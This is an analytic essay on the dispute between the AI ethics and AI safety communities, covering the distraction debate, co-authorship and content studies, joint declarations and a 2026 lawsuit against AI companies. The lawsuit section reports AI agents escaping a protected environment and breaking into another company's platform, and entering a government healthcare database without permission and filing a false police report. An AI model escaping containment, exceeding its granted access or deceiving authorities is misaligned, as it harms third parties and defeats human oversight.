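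Critics objected to the warning's signatories, some of whom ran the companies building the technology, and to the word "priority", since making one danger a priority presumably moves others down the list. Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and describes himself as nearer to the safety side, collected the responses in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023). Meredith Whittaker, a founder of the AI Now Institute, spoke of a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problems regulation needs to solve. *Nature*'s editors wrote that talk of AI destroying humanity served the companies' agenda. Buolamwini said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislators' attention.

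Some critics added that the people deciding which fears count live in rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* includes the charge that wealthy parties in the Global North try to minimise future suffering while remaining ignorant of present suffering. Its example is Kenya, which had misinformation wars before large language models existed. Governments in the Global South have since made similar complaints about whose problems come first.

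### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, also attacked the ideas behind the warnings. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these are beliefs about improving human beings with technology, settling space or creating superhuman minds. Rationalism and effective altruism are also communities, and both helped build the field of AI safety.

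On DAIR's page for their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas have roots in Anglo-American eugenics and motivate much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. On this account, executives who promise utopia and researchers who fear extinction share a picture of the future and use it to excuse harm to people alive today. Gebru and Torres ask researchers to give up on a machine that does everything and build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test.

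In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan concedes part of this. Marc Andreessen, an investor who thinks delaying AI causes deaths, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks building it will probably kill everyone, do share assumptions that outsiders rarely notice. But Brennan denies that people who hold one of the seven beliefs hold them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. To the charge that longtermists would sacrifice the living, Brennan replies that their large funders also support charities for people alive now, and that anyone who defends climate policy already accepts burdens today for the benefit of people not yet born.

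Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. People who expect AI to threaten extinction within thirty years worry about AI, and people who don't expect this worry about something else. That seems mostly right about individuals but less convincing about institutions, because a funder's moral views affect which uncertain forecasts it pays people to investigate. The history of an idea can't settle whether it is true. Engineers may be able to build a machine they can't control even if eugenicists once hoped for superior minds. Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is a stronger demand than the pause letter's.

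### Is it a distraction?

The distraction argument has three premises:

1. Attention, money and political time are limited.
2. Warnings of catastrophe take some of them away from present harms.
3. AI companies gain when this happens, and so have a reason to encourage it.

Four researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 gave the best account of how the distraction might work. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about what matters, so public attention tends to settle on one subject. Grunewald accepts that attention is limited but denies that this proves a trade-off between concerns about AI. Worry about extinction could instead take attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or make people curious about AI's other faults.

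Both can be right, depending on the setting. Newspaper coverage of AI can grow for years, but a two-day meeting of ministers has a fixed number of sessions. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophic risk. Grunewald counts this as evidence of crowding out, but only weak evidence, because an international meeting has good reason to choose dangers that cross borders. The British organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. This is the most worrying case for someone who wants a single treaty on safety, access and sustainability, since treaty negotiators also work with a short agenda.

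*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test so far of whether warnings about existential risk reduce public concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, a second read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

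Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings compared with the control group. The p-values, in brackets, are adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. A low value means chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

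| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

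The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In the second study, participants thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The larger third study did not reproduce the drop. In every group, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

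This is good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which frightening headlines make readers stop caring about bias or jobs. It is a limited test of scarcity, because participants rated each danger separately and could rate them all highly without having to divide a fixed budget. They also read five headlines in one sitting, while the argument concerns months of coverage. The experiment measured public concern rather than the allocation of grants, research posts or legislators' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat AI as human, describes the question as contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible, and it leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

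Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise public concern more effectively than extinction does. Most of these researchers work for organisations that want stronger AI governance, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

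Grunewald looked at grants from two large American foundations that support AI ethics. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, a rise from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. Its support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures make a collapse in funding very unlikely, but they don't show what the foundations would have given without the warnings. Grants to a few well-known recipients are also weak evidence about funding for smaller groups. Foundations take months to decide, so a slower shift of money would not appear in these figures.

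He also compared Google searches. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. For most topics he could not distinguish the effect from zero. He calls this weak evidence, since anything else that affected both kinds of search would bias the estimate.

Experts have not all turned their attention to catastrophe either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for the years to 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each kind. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with the loss of a shared sense of reality. This mixture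 would be surprising if one agenda had driven out the other, although the survey did not measure what employers pay experts to study.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as security. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) add that California's governor signed laws on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. They judge the distraction argument largely unsupported. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves.

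A list of topics doesn't show how strong each provision is. The main binding duty in Biden's order required companies to report on the training and testing of very large models, while many passages on fairness gave guidance to government agencies. Congress did not pass most of the bills. The record shows that politicians did not forget present harms, but a critic can still argue that they used weaker tools to address those harms. Nobody seems to have measured how research jobs or legislators' time were divided between present harms and catastrophic risk.

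The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI hype, publicly gave up the distraction argument. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he wrote that he had been wrong about distraction, both for individual opinions and for the coalitions that influence policy. He thought the two coalitions had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. Bristow and colleagues had recommended this kind of public admission as a way to ease the conflict.

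A company that warns about its own future power also advertises that power. It may gain a say when officials write rules, and it can steer them towards rules for machines that do not exist yet. *Nature*'s editors added that such warnings encourage nations to race to develop AI. Swoboda and colleagues answer that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for investment in generative AI, which grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They also think a company takes a risk by telling regulators that its product might kill everyone.

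Companies can profit from playing down catastrophic risk as well as from warning about it. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, warned in 2023 against letting speculation crowd out "proximate" challenges. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction a distraction. Meta releases open-weight models and had good commercial reasons to oppose limits on powerful systems, just as OpenAI may have had reasons to prefer rules that only large companies can meet. A company's interest in an argument is a reason to check it, but little evidence of whether it is true.

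### The complaint from the safety side

Safety researchers complain, for their part, that ridicule of future risks left governments unprepared for them. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price answered *Nature*'s editors with a principle from ordinary risk management, that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Anyone who wants to drop the subject of extinction therefore has to show that it is extremely unlikely, and calling it speculative is not enough. The dismissive view reached legislators. In 2024 a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, while accepting that it could not rule out catastrophe.

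In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reversed the distraction argument, arguing that concerns about AI ethics had made the word "safety" toxic to the Trump administration and to many in Congress. He found these people willing to discuss catastrophe once someone could explain it to them, but thought the word's reputation made it hard to get them to listen. He offered no measurements, so his claim needs testing as much as the distraction argument does.

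It is hard to show that the critics did much to weaken preparation. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models in 2023, and Biden issued his executive order on AI the same year, when the distraction argument was most prominent. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, citing American leadership in AI, a reason largely unrelated to *Nature*'s editorials. Competition between companies and between countries seems a more likely cause of weak preparation than scepticism among academics.

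Incidents in 2026, including one in July that involved AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), make it harder to call such failures imaginary, because investigators now have cases to examine. Ethics researchers, who prefer documented harm, can study these cases with their usual methods. But we can't judge how likely extinction is from an incident that people survive and repair, and such an incident is not evidence that governments would have prevented it if ethics researchers had kept quiet. The incidents may support the point that Gebru and her colleagues made in 2023, since a company chose to build and release each agent and should answer for it.

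### Safety on whose terms?

In July 2023, between the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous but argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit both current and potential dangers. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* explains this as placing the risks of an AI system within the wider social systems it belongs to.

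A purely technical test of the imported health adviser would put medical questions to the model and count the wrong answers. A sociotechnical test would also check whether a tired nurse notices a wrong answer, whether the company rewards staff who report faults, and whether a patient can complain. Some of the worst failures may come from these conditions, because even an accurate model can do harm in a clinic where nobody dares to overrule it. The title also raises the question of who should set the research agenda. Governments were about to spend a great deal on safety, and a small group of technical specialists was defining the term.

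In November 2023, Lazar helped to organise a Stanford HAI workshop that brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability (*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). A weakness of the sociotechnical approach is that better complaints procedures will not reveal a model that has learned to behave well only during tests, so someone still has to do the technical work. Lazar and Nelson's argument is strongest as a case for adding expertise and is less useful for deciding which problem to fund first.

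Others disagreed about whether to widen the meaning of "safety" at all. When Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety in November 2023 to include threats to individuals and communities, Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, complained that she had still anchored policy to the idea of "safe AI". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) instead argues that the field should include bias, misinformation and privacy, and that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. A broad definition makes it easier for ethics researchers to claim a share of safety budgets, but it does not help officials decide how to divide them. A company can also pass a "safety" test without giving anyone a right to refuse its product.

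### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024) tries to join the two agendas in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* by distinguishing two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

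She illustrates the slower route with a story set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems make each other worse. For example, people resist surveillance, so governments increase it, and trust falls further. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Unstable markets crash, people do not believe what officials tell them, and governments busy with unrest at home fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

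Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had argued similarly in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that present AI could worsen other existential dangers even if nobody ever built an uncontrollable machine. The pause letter cited their paper next to "Stochastic Parrots".

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 from one region to the rest showed. But the world also recovered from the pandemic, and her scenario includes no reason why people could never rebuild. The scenario also depends on a shock that safety researchers already fear, a coordinated attack on the power supply of three continents. Such an attack would be a catastrophe in a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the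 slow decline. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one and calls for computer simulations to investigate it, but nobody can say how likely either route is until someone builds convincing ones.

Her distinction is more useful for designing institutions. For decisive risks, she recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for trouble spreading between banks. A treaty that covered only decisive risks would need inspectors at a few companies and data centres. Adding accumulative risks would require information from hospitals, courts, employers and electricity grids in every member country, which many governments would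 resist.

Whether this argument joins the two agendas depends on the harm. For harms that compound, the two groups could share data and support the same rules. Safety researchers who accept the argument have a reason to care about surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power, which they might otherwise have left to others. Ethics researchers gain a reply to the charge that their problems are small.

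But on this argument, those harms matter because of what they lead to. Suppose the health adviser keeps giving worse advice in a minority language whose speakers are too few and too poor for their distrust to unsettle anyone else. An ethics researcher would say that the company has wronged them and should put it right. The accumulative view alone gives no reason to fix the errors unless they weaken society as a whole. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications, and she does not claim that the others are unimportant. Still, part of the ethics agenda concerns what people are owed whatever happens to civilisation, and that part cannot be expressed in terms of existential risk.

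## How separate the communities are, and where they have joined forces, 2023 to 2026

The quarrels of 2020 to 2023 involved a few dozen prominent people, who may not have been typical of their fields. Two teams have since examined thousands of papers to see how far apart ordinary researchers are. Both report a deep divide, which is real but not as deep as their headline figures suggest. Over the same years, campaigners from both communities began signing the same letters, and in November 2026 a consumer group and an AI safety group jointly sued the leading AI companies.

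### Who writes papers with whom

To study co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, mostly on machine learning and language processing but including FAccT and AIES. They searched these for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact". The search returned many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to select those mainly about safety or ethics, based on their titles and abstracts. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

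Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and otherwise as mixed. They labelled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers together, then dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.

Their main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They calculated it as the share of co-author links that join two people from the same field, which was 83.1%. This was significantly higher than in two null models, which are randomised versions of the network. One kept every link but randomly reassigned the field labels. The other kept each author's number of links but reshuffled their co-authors.

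Overall, 83.1% of links stay inside a field, but the figures for the separate fields are lower. Safety researchers have 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers have 68.2% with other ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the fields counts only once in the total, but once in each field's figure. For example, if there were 100 links between the fields, 277 links inside safety would give 277/377, or 73.5%, and 214 inside ethics would give 214/314, or 68.2%. In total, 491 of 591 links would stay inside a field, or 83.1%.

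That sum works only if the network has two kinds of author, but 2,328 of its 4,564 authors (51%) belong to a third, mixed group. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted these authors, but the arithmetic implies that they either left them out or assigned each one to a side. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes only the half of regular authors who never mix the two vocabularies, and who were therefore likely to look divided. If they assigned them to sides, a collaboration between two people who each work on both fairness and robustness could count as a link within safety. So the figure doesn't establish that four out of five collaborations stay inside one field.

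Still, the unmixed authors mostly write with people in their own field. If they ignored field when choosing co-authors, only about half of their links would stay within one field. Some people also probably count as mixed only because of one ambiguous word, since "transparency" was on the ethics list and "AI transparency" was on the safety list.

Roytburg and Miller's second claim is that the connection between the fields is fragile. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of it to 5% of papers, but their results concern authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure is still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so nearly all of the concentration would appear however one divided the researchers. A few prolific authors connect the whole network, as they do in many fields.

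A chain of at most five co-author links connects 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. This suggests that AI ethics is more a collection of small groups than a single community, perhaps because its members come from law, philosophy and sociology as well as computer science.

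### How papers treat the other field

People can read each other's work without writing papers together, so in the October 2026 version of their study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what the papers contain. They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously it discusses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework). Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low scores.

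| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 96% | about 95% | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 papers |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 papers |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 papers |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the scores cannot show whether anyone refused. Someone who writes about making image classifiers resistant to noise falls into this category just because they have no reason to discuss the other field. I expect many pairs of neighbouring specialities would produce a similar result, so the 95.4% mostly measures specialisation. A more telling finding is that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never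 refer to the other field.

Fewer than 1% of papers are openly hostile to the other field. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control assume systems work better than they do. Safety papers mention the other field more often, but usually in passing or by listing ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing them.

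The two fields cooperate and clash mainly over how to align AI with human values. About 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, against 10% of disengaged papers. Reward modelling features in 25% of bridging papers, 38% of confrontational ones and 10% of disengaged ones. It means training a system to predict which answers people will prefer, then using its predictions to train another system. In the bridging papers, researchers typically use a safety method of this kind to work on an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. In the confrontational papers, they argue that contested values cannot be combined into a single target.

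The two communities almost never engage with each other on robustness, meaning how well a system holds up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. A fifth of disengaged papers deal with it, but none of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers do. This is a pity, because the imported health adviser's errors in a minority language would concern both communities.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest several joint projects, and the most useful may be a study of how safeguards interfere with one another. Filters that reduce toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups, and it is harder to train a system to be both private and robust than to be just one of these. A safety team and an ethics team could each improve the health adviser by their own standards but make it worse by the other's. Public oversight is another gap, since 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields discuss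 what powers and knowledge overseers need, but only one of the 21 bridging ethics papers does.

All these counts depend on a language model's judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, including every paper that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very good. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later figures are not an independent check because the model's reasons had influenced the human scores.

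They also examined only 100 of the more than 3,000 papers the model had classified as disengaged, so they may have missed some bridging papers. They excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", the approach of Lazar and Nelson, where one would first look for such papers. It is safe to say that a few per cent of papers seriously discuss the other field, but I wouldn't rely on the difference between 59 and 72.

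### A community with its own schools

Paper counts don't explain how the fields came to be so separate. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, offer part of an answer. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, and they study four places where it does so:

- web forums and career advice
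- forecasting of AI progress
- safety research
- prize competitions

They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, works through *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models, reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings, and could become an experienced safety researcher without ever having to meet anyone from AI ethics. Money helped the AI safety community grow quickly. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund. The fund collapsed with his exchange within the year, but the community continued without it.

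Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. They could work on questions that university departments thought eccentric, but they heard less from people who would have challenged their assumptions. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, where much of this work appears, so their network covers only AI safety work presented at conferences. Ahmed and colleagues did not study AI ethics in depth. That field has its own conferences, funders and habits of thought, and a similar study might find that it is insular too.

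Some ethics organisations keep their distance from longtermists on principle. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects the way longtermists reason about them. Müller and Spielkamp explained its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* in September 2025. They object that longtermists' expected-value calculations let a speculative risk of extinction override the rights of people alive now, and conclude that as long as such frameworks dominate, "genuine dialogue remains impossible".

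That may be true of strict longtermists, but the disagreement matters less in politics than they suggest. A legislator deciding how to vote on a bill does not need its supporters to share a moral philosophy.

### The fight over state laws

A dispute in the US Congress in 2025 tested whether the communities would join forces. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the clause argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in competing with China, and several of the largest technology companies lobbied for it. In the Senate, its sponsors tied the ban to federal money for broadband.

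The clause had few other supporters. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did seventeen Republican governors. Civil-rights organisations, trade unions, child-safety campaigners and AI safety groups such as Encode opposed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in *The New York Times*. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

These opponents were protecting different things. Ethics groups wanted to keep laws like Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by automated systems. Safety groups wanted to leave room for bills on frontier models in California and New York. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the final move against the clause, was concerned about children and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. None of them had to decide which state laws were good, because they asked only that states remain free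 to pass them. This was a nearly pure example of an incompletely theorized agreement, and it worked because the measure was so narrow. The coalition was also entirely defensive, and it had no common bill to propose when President Trump ordered the Justice Department that December to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Red lines and superintelligence

Two international appeals followed within a month of each other. On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the opening week of the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and several former heads of state. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and on how to enforce those limits.

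The signatories named dangers from both agendas, among them engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, the manipulation of children and systematic violations of human rights. The organisers gave examples of possible limits, such as bans on mass surveillance and on systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the choice to governments. This made room for people who would set quite different limits. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed as individuals, but none of those companies signed as an organisation. Leaving the list open is a reasonable way to start a negotiation, but it postpones the harder task of agreeing on the limits.

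The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, was much more specific. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 signatories soon afterwards. They included Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

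The signatories gave different reasons for signing in the institute's announcement, which it later republished as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Russell spoke of extinction. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, mentioned inequality, human rights and the planet. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called such machines immoral as well as dangerous, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about products that groom children and serve advertisements. Unlike the pause letter, this statement let people sign for their own reasons.

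In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, one of the organisers wrote that he had invited the chief executive of every American frontier company to sign and that none had. Several of them had signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, which committed them to nothing. The organiser sees this as a split within AI safety. Some people think somebody will build superintelligence anyway, because of competition or China, so careful people should get there first. Others think nobody should race to build it. On this question, many safety researchers now agree more with the industry's critics than with colleagues in the companies.

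The best-known critics from AI ethics do not seem to have joined them, since the announcement mentions none of the people who led the attack on the pause letter. One likely reason is an objection that Futurism's *Steves Unite* raised at the time, that AI does not have to be superintelligent to do harm. Chatbots and image generators already spread misinformation, produce pornographic pictures of people without their consent and worsen mental illness, and a ban on superintelligence would leave these products on sale.

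Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected from the other direction. In an exchange reported by Mowshowitz, he argued that only a world body with enormous power could enforce such a ban, and that this body might be worse than the danger. He also could not see how anyone would do the research needed to prove a system safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a fair defence of making a demand before its details are ready. But the details may decide whether this ban is possible, because nobody knows how to tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, whereas an inspector can count the children in a factory.

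### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The most detailed of the joint texts, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), came out in March 2026. According to Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, its supporters wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. They included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer group Public Citizen. By late 2026 the declaration's website listed 908 people and 313 organisations.

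Its 33 principles include an off-switch for powerful systems and a prohibition on superintelligence in much the same terms as the October statement, but they also go well beyond catastrophic risk. Others would ban AI monopolies, make companies label AI-generated content, give people control over their data and protect children from chatbots that exploit their attachment. Developers would be liable for defects, and executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm. An AI system that gives medical advice would have to meet the duties of a medical professional, including informed consent, which would address several of the questions an ethics researcher would ask about the imported health adviser.

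Meredith Whittaker, who in 2023 had called talk of extinction a ghost story, endorsed this text, which would ban superintelligence. She may not have changed her mind about how likely extinction is. Someone who thinks superintelligence is improbable can still support forbidding companies to build it, especially if the same document makes them liable for the products they sell now.

The organisers deliberately kept out leading industry figures such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk because they were worried about concentrated corporate power, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The exclusion was either incomplete or temporary, because the signatories now include Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft's AI division. *Futurism* had remarked on his absence, among others, from the October statement.

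The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, supported only the "spirit" of the principles and published its own statement. It asked for stronger collective bargaining, a say for workers in how companies develop AI, and protection of civil rights. It also warned against treating AI adoption as inevitable.

None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions discrimination, the subject on which AI ethics was largely founded, or energy, water or emissions. One is that people should share AI's prosperity broadly, but nothing in the text concerns poorer countries' access to AI. The coalition's breadth probably explains why discrimination is missing, since Bannon and Progressive Democrats of America can agree about children and monopolies much more easily than about race. The declaration is the nearest thing to a shared programme that these campaigns have produced,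 but it is written for the United States and joins safety to consumer protection more than to the equity agenda.

The institute also published a survey of 1,004 likely voters, in which 80% chose humans in charge with strong oversight and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. The wording made the first option easy to choose, and the institute was running an advertising campaign on the subject at the time. Still, the result helps to explain why politicians from both parties were willing to be seen with the coalition.

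### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. The pause letter had asked for a six-month pause. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

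Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with a July incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and broke into another company's platform. OpenAI took days to notice. The plaintiffs add that AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They then quote the companies' own leaders. Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

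The plaintiffs use warnings of this kind as admissions, although many critics dismissed such warnings as advertising in 2023. The plaintiffs also combine the two communities' ways of arguing by using documented harm to support a warning about loss of control.

The case looks difficult. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs list five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving systems. No American statute bans either by name. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice. When the groups filed, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

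The plaintiffs do not include the Future of Life Institute or any of the main AI ethics research institutes. Their absence may mean little, since lawyers choose plaintiffs partly for legal standing. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) includes bioweapons and cyberattacks, which shows how far a consumer group has moved towards the safety agenda. But the four groups are united more by their opponent than by a shared plan. If the companies offered strong protections for children to settle the case, the Heat Initiative would have good reason to be interested, though the Alliance for Secure AI would gain almost nothing.

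### Allies at home, and the rest of the world

Campaigners can win a Senate vote without a shared programme, but an international agreement needs one because governments will ask what they are supposed to do and who will pay for it. Unfortunately, the joint texts that say most about fairness between countries are the vaguest. Alondra Nelson and Bengio co-sponsored a declaration in 2024 that tied AI to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and to privacy, fairness and dignity. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”* lists people from Alibaba, IBM and the Center for AI Safety among the signatories. A text that people from an American safety group and a Chinese technology company can both sign probably does not require much of either.

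The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other senior statesmen and women, published a declaration that Bengio also signed. They wanted AI safety to cover AI's social, political and economic effects, and they saw an essential role for the United Nations. Their position is close to what Lazar and Nelson asked for in 2023, and it likewise leaves open which concerns should take priority.

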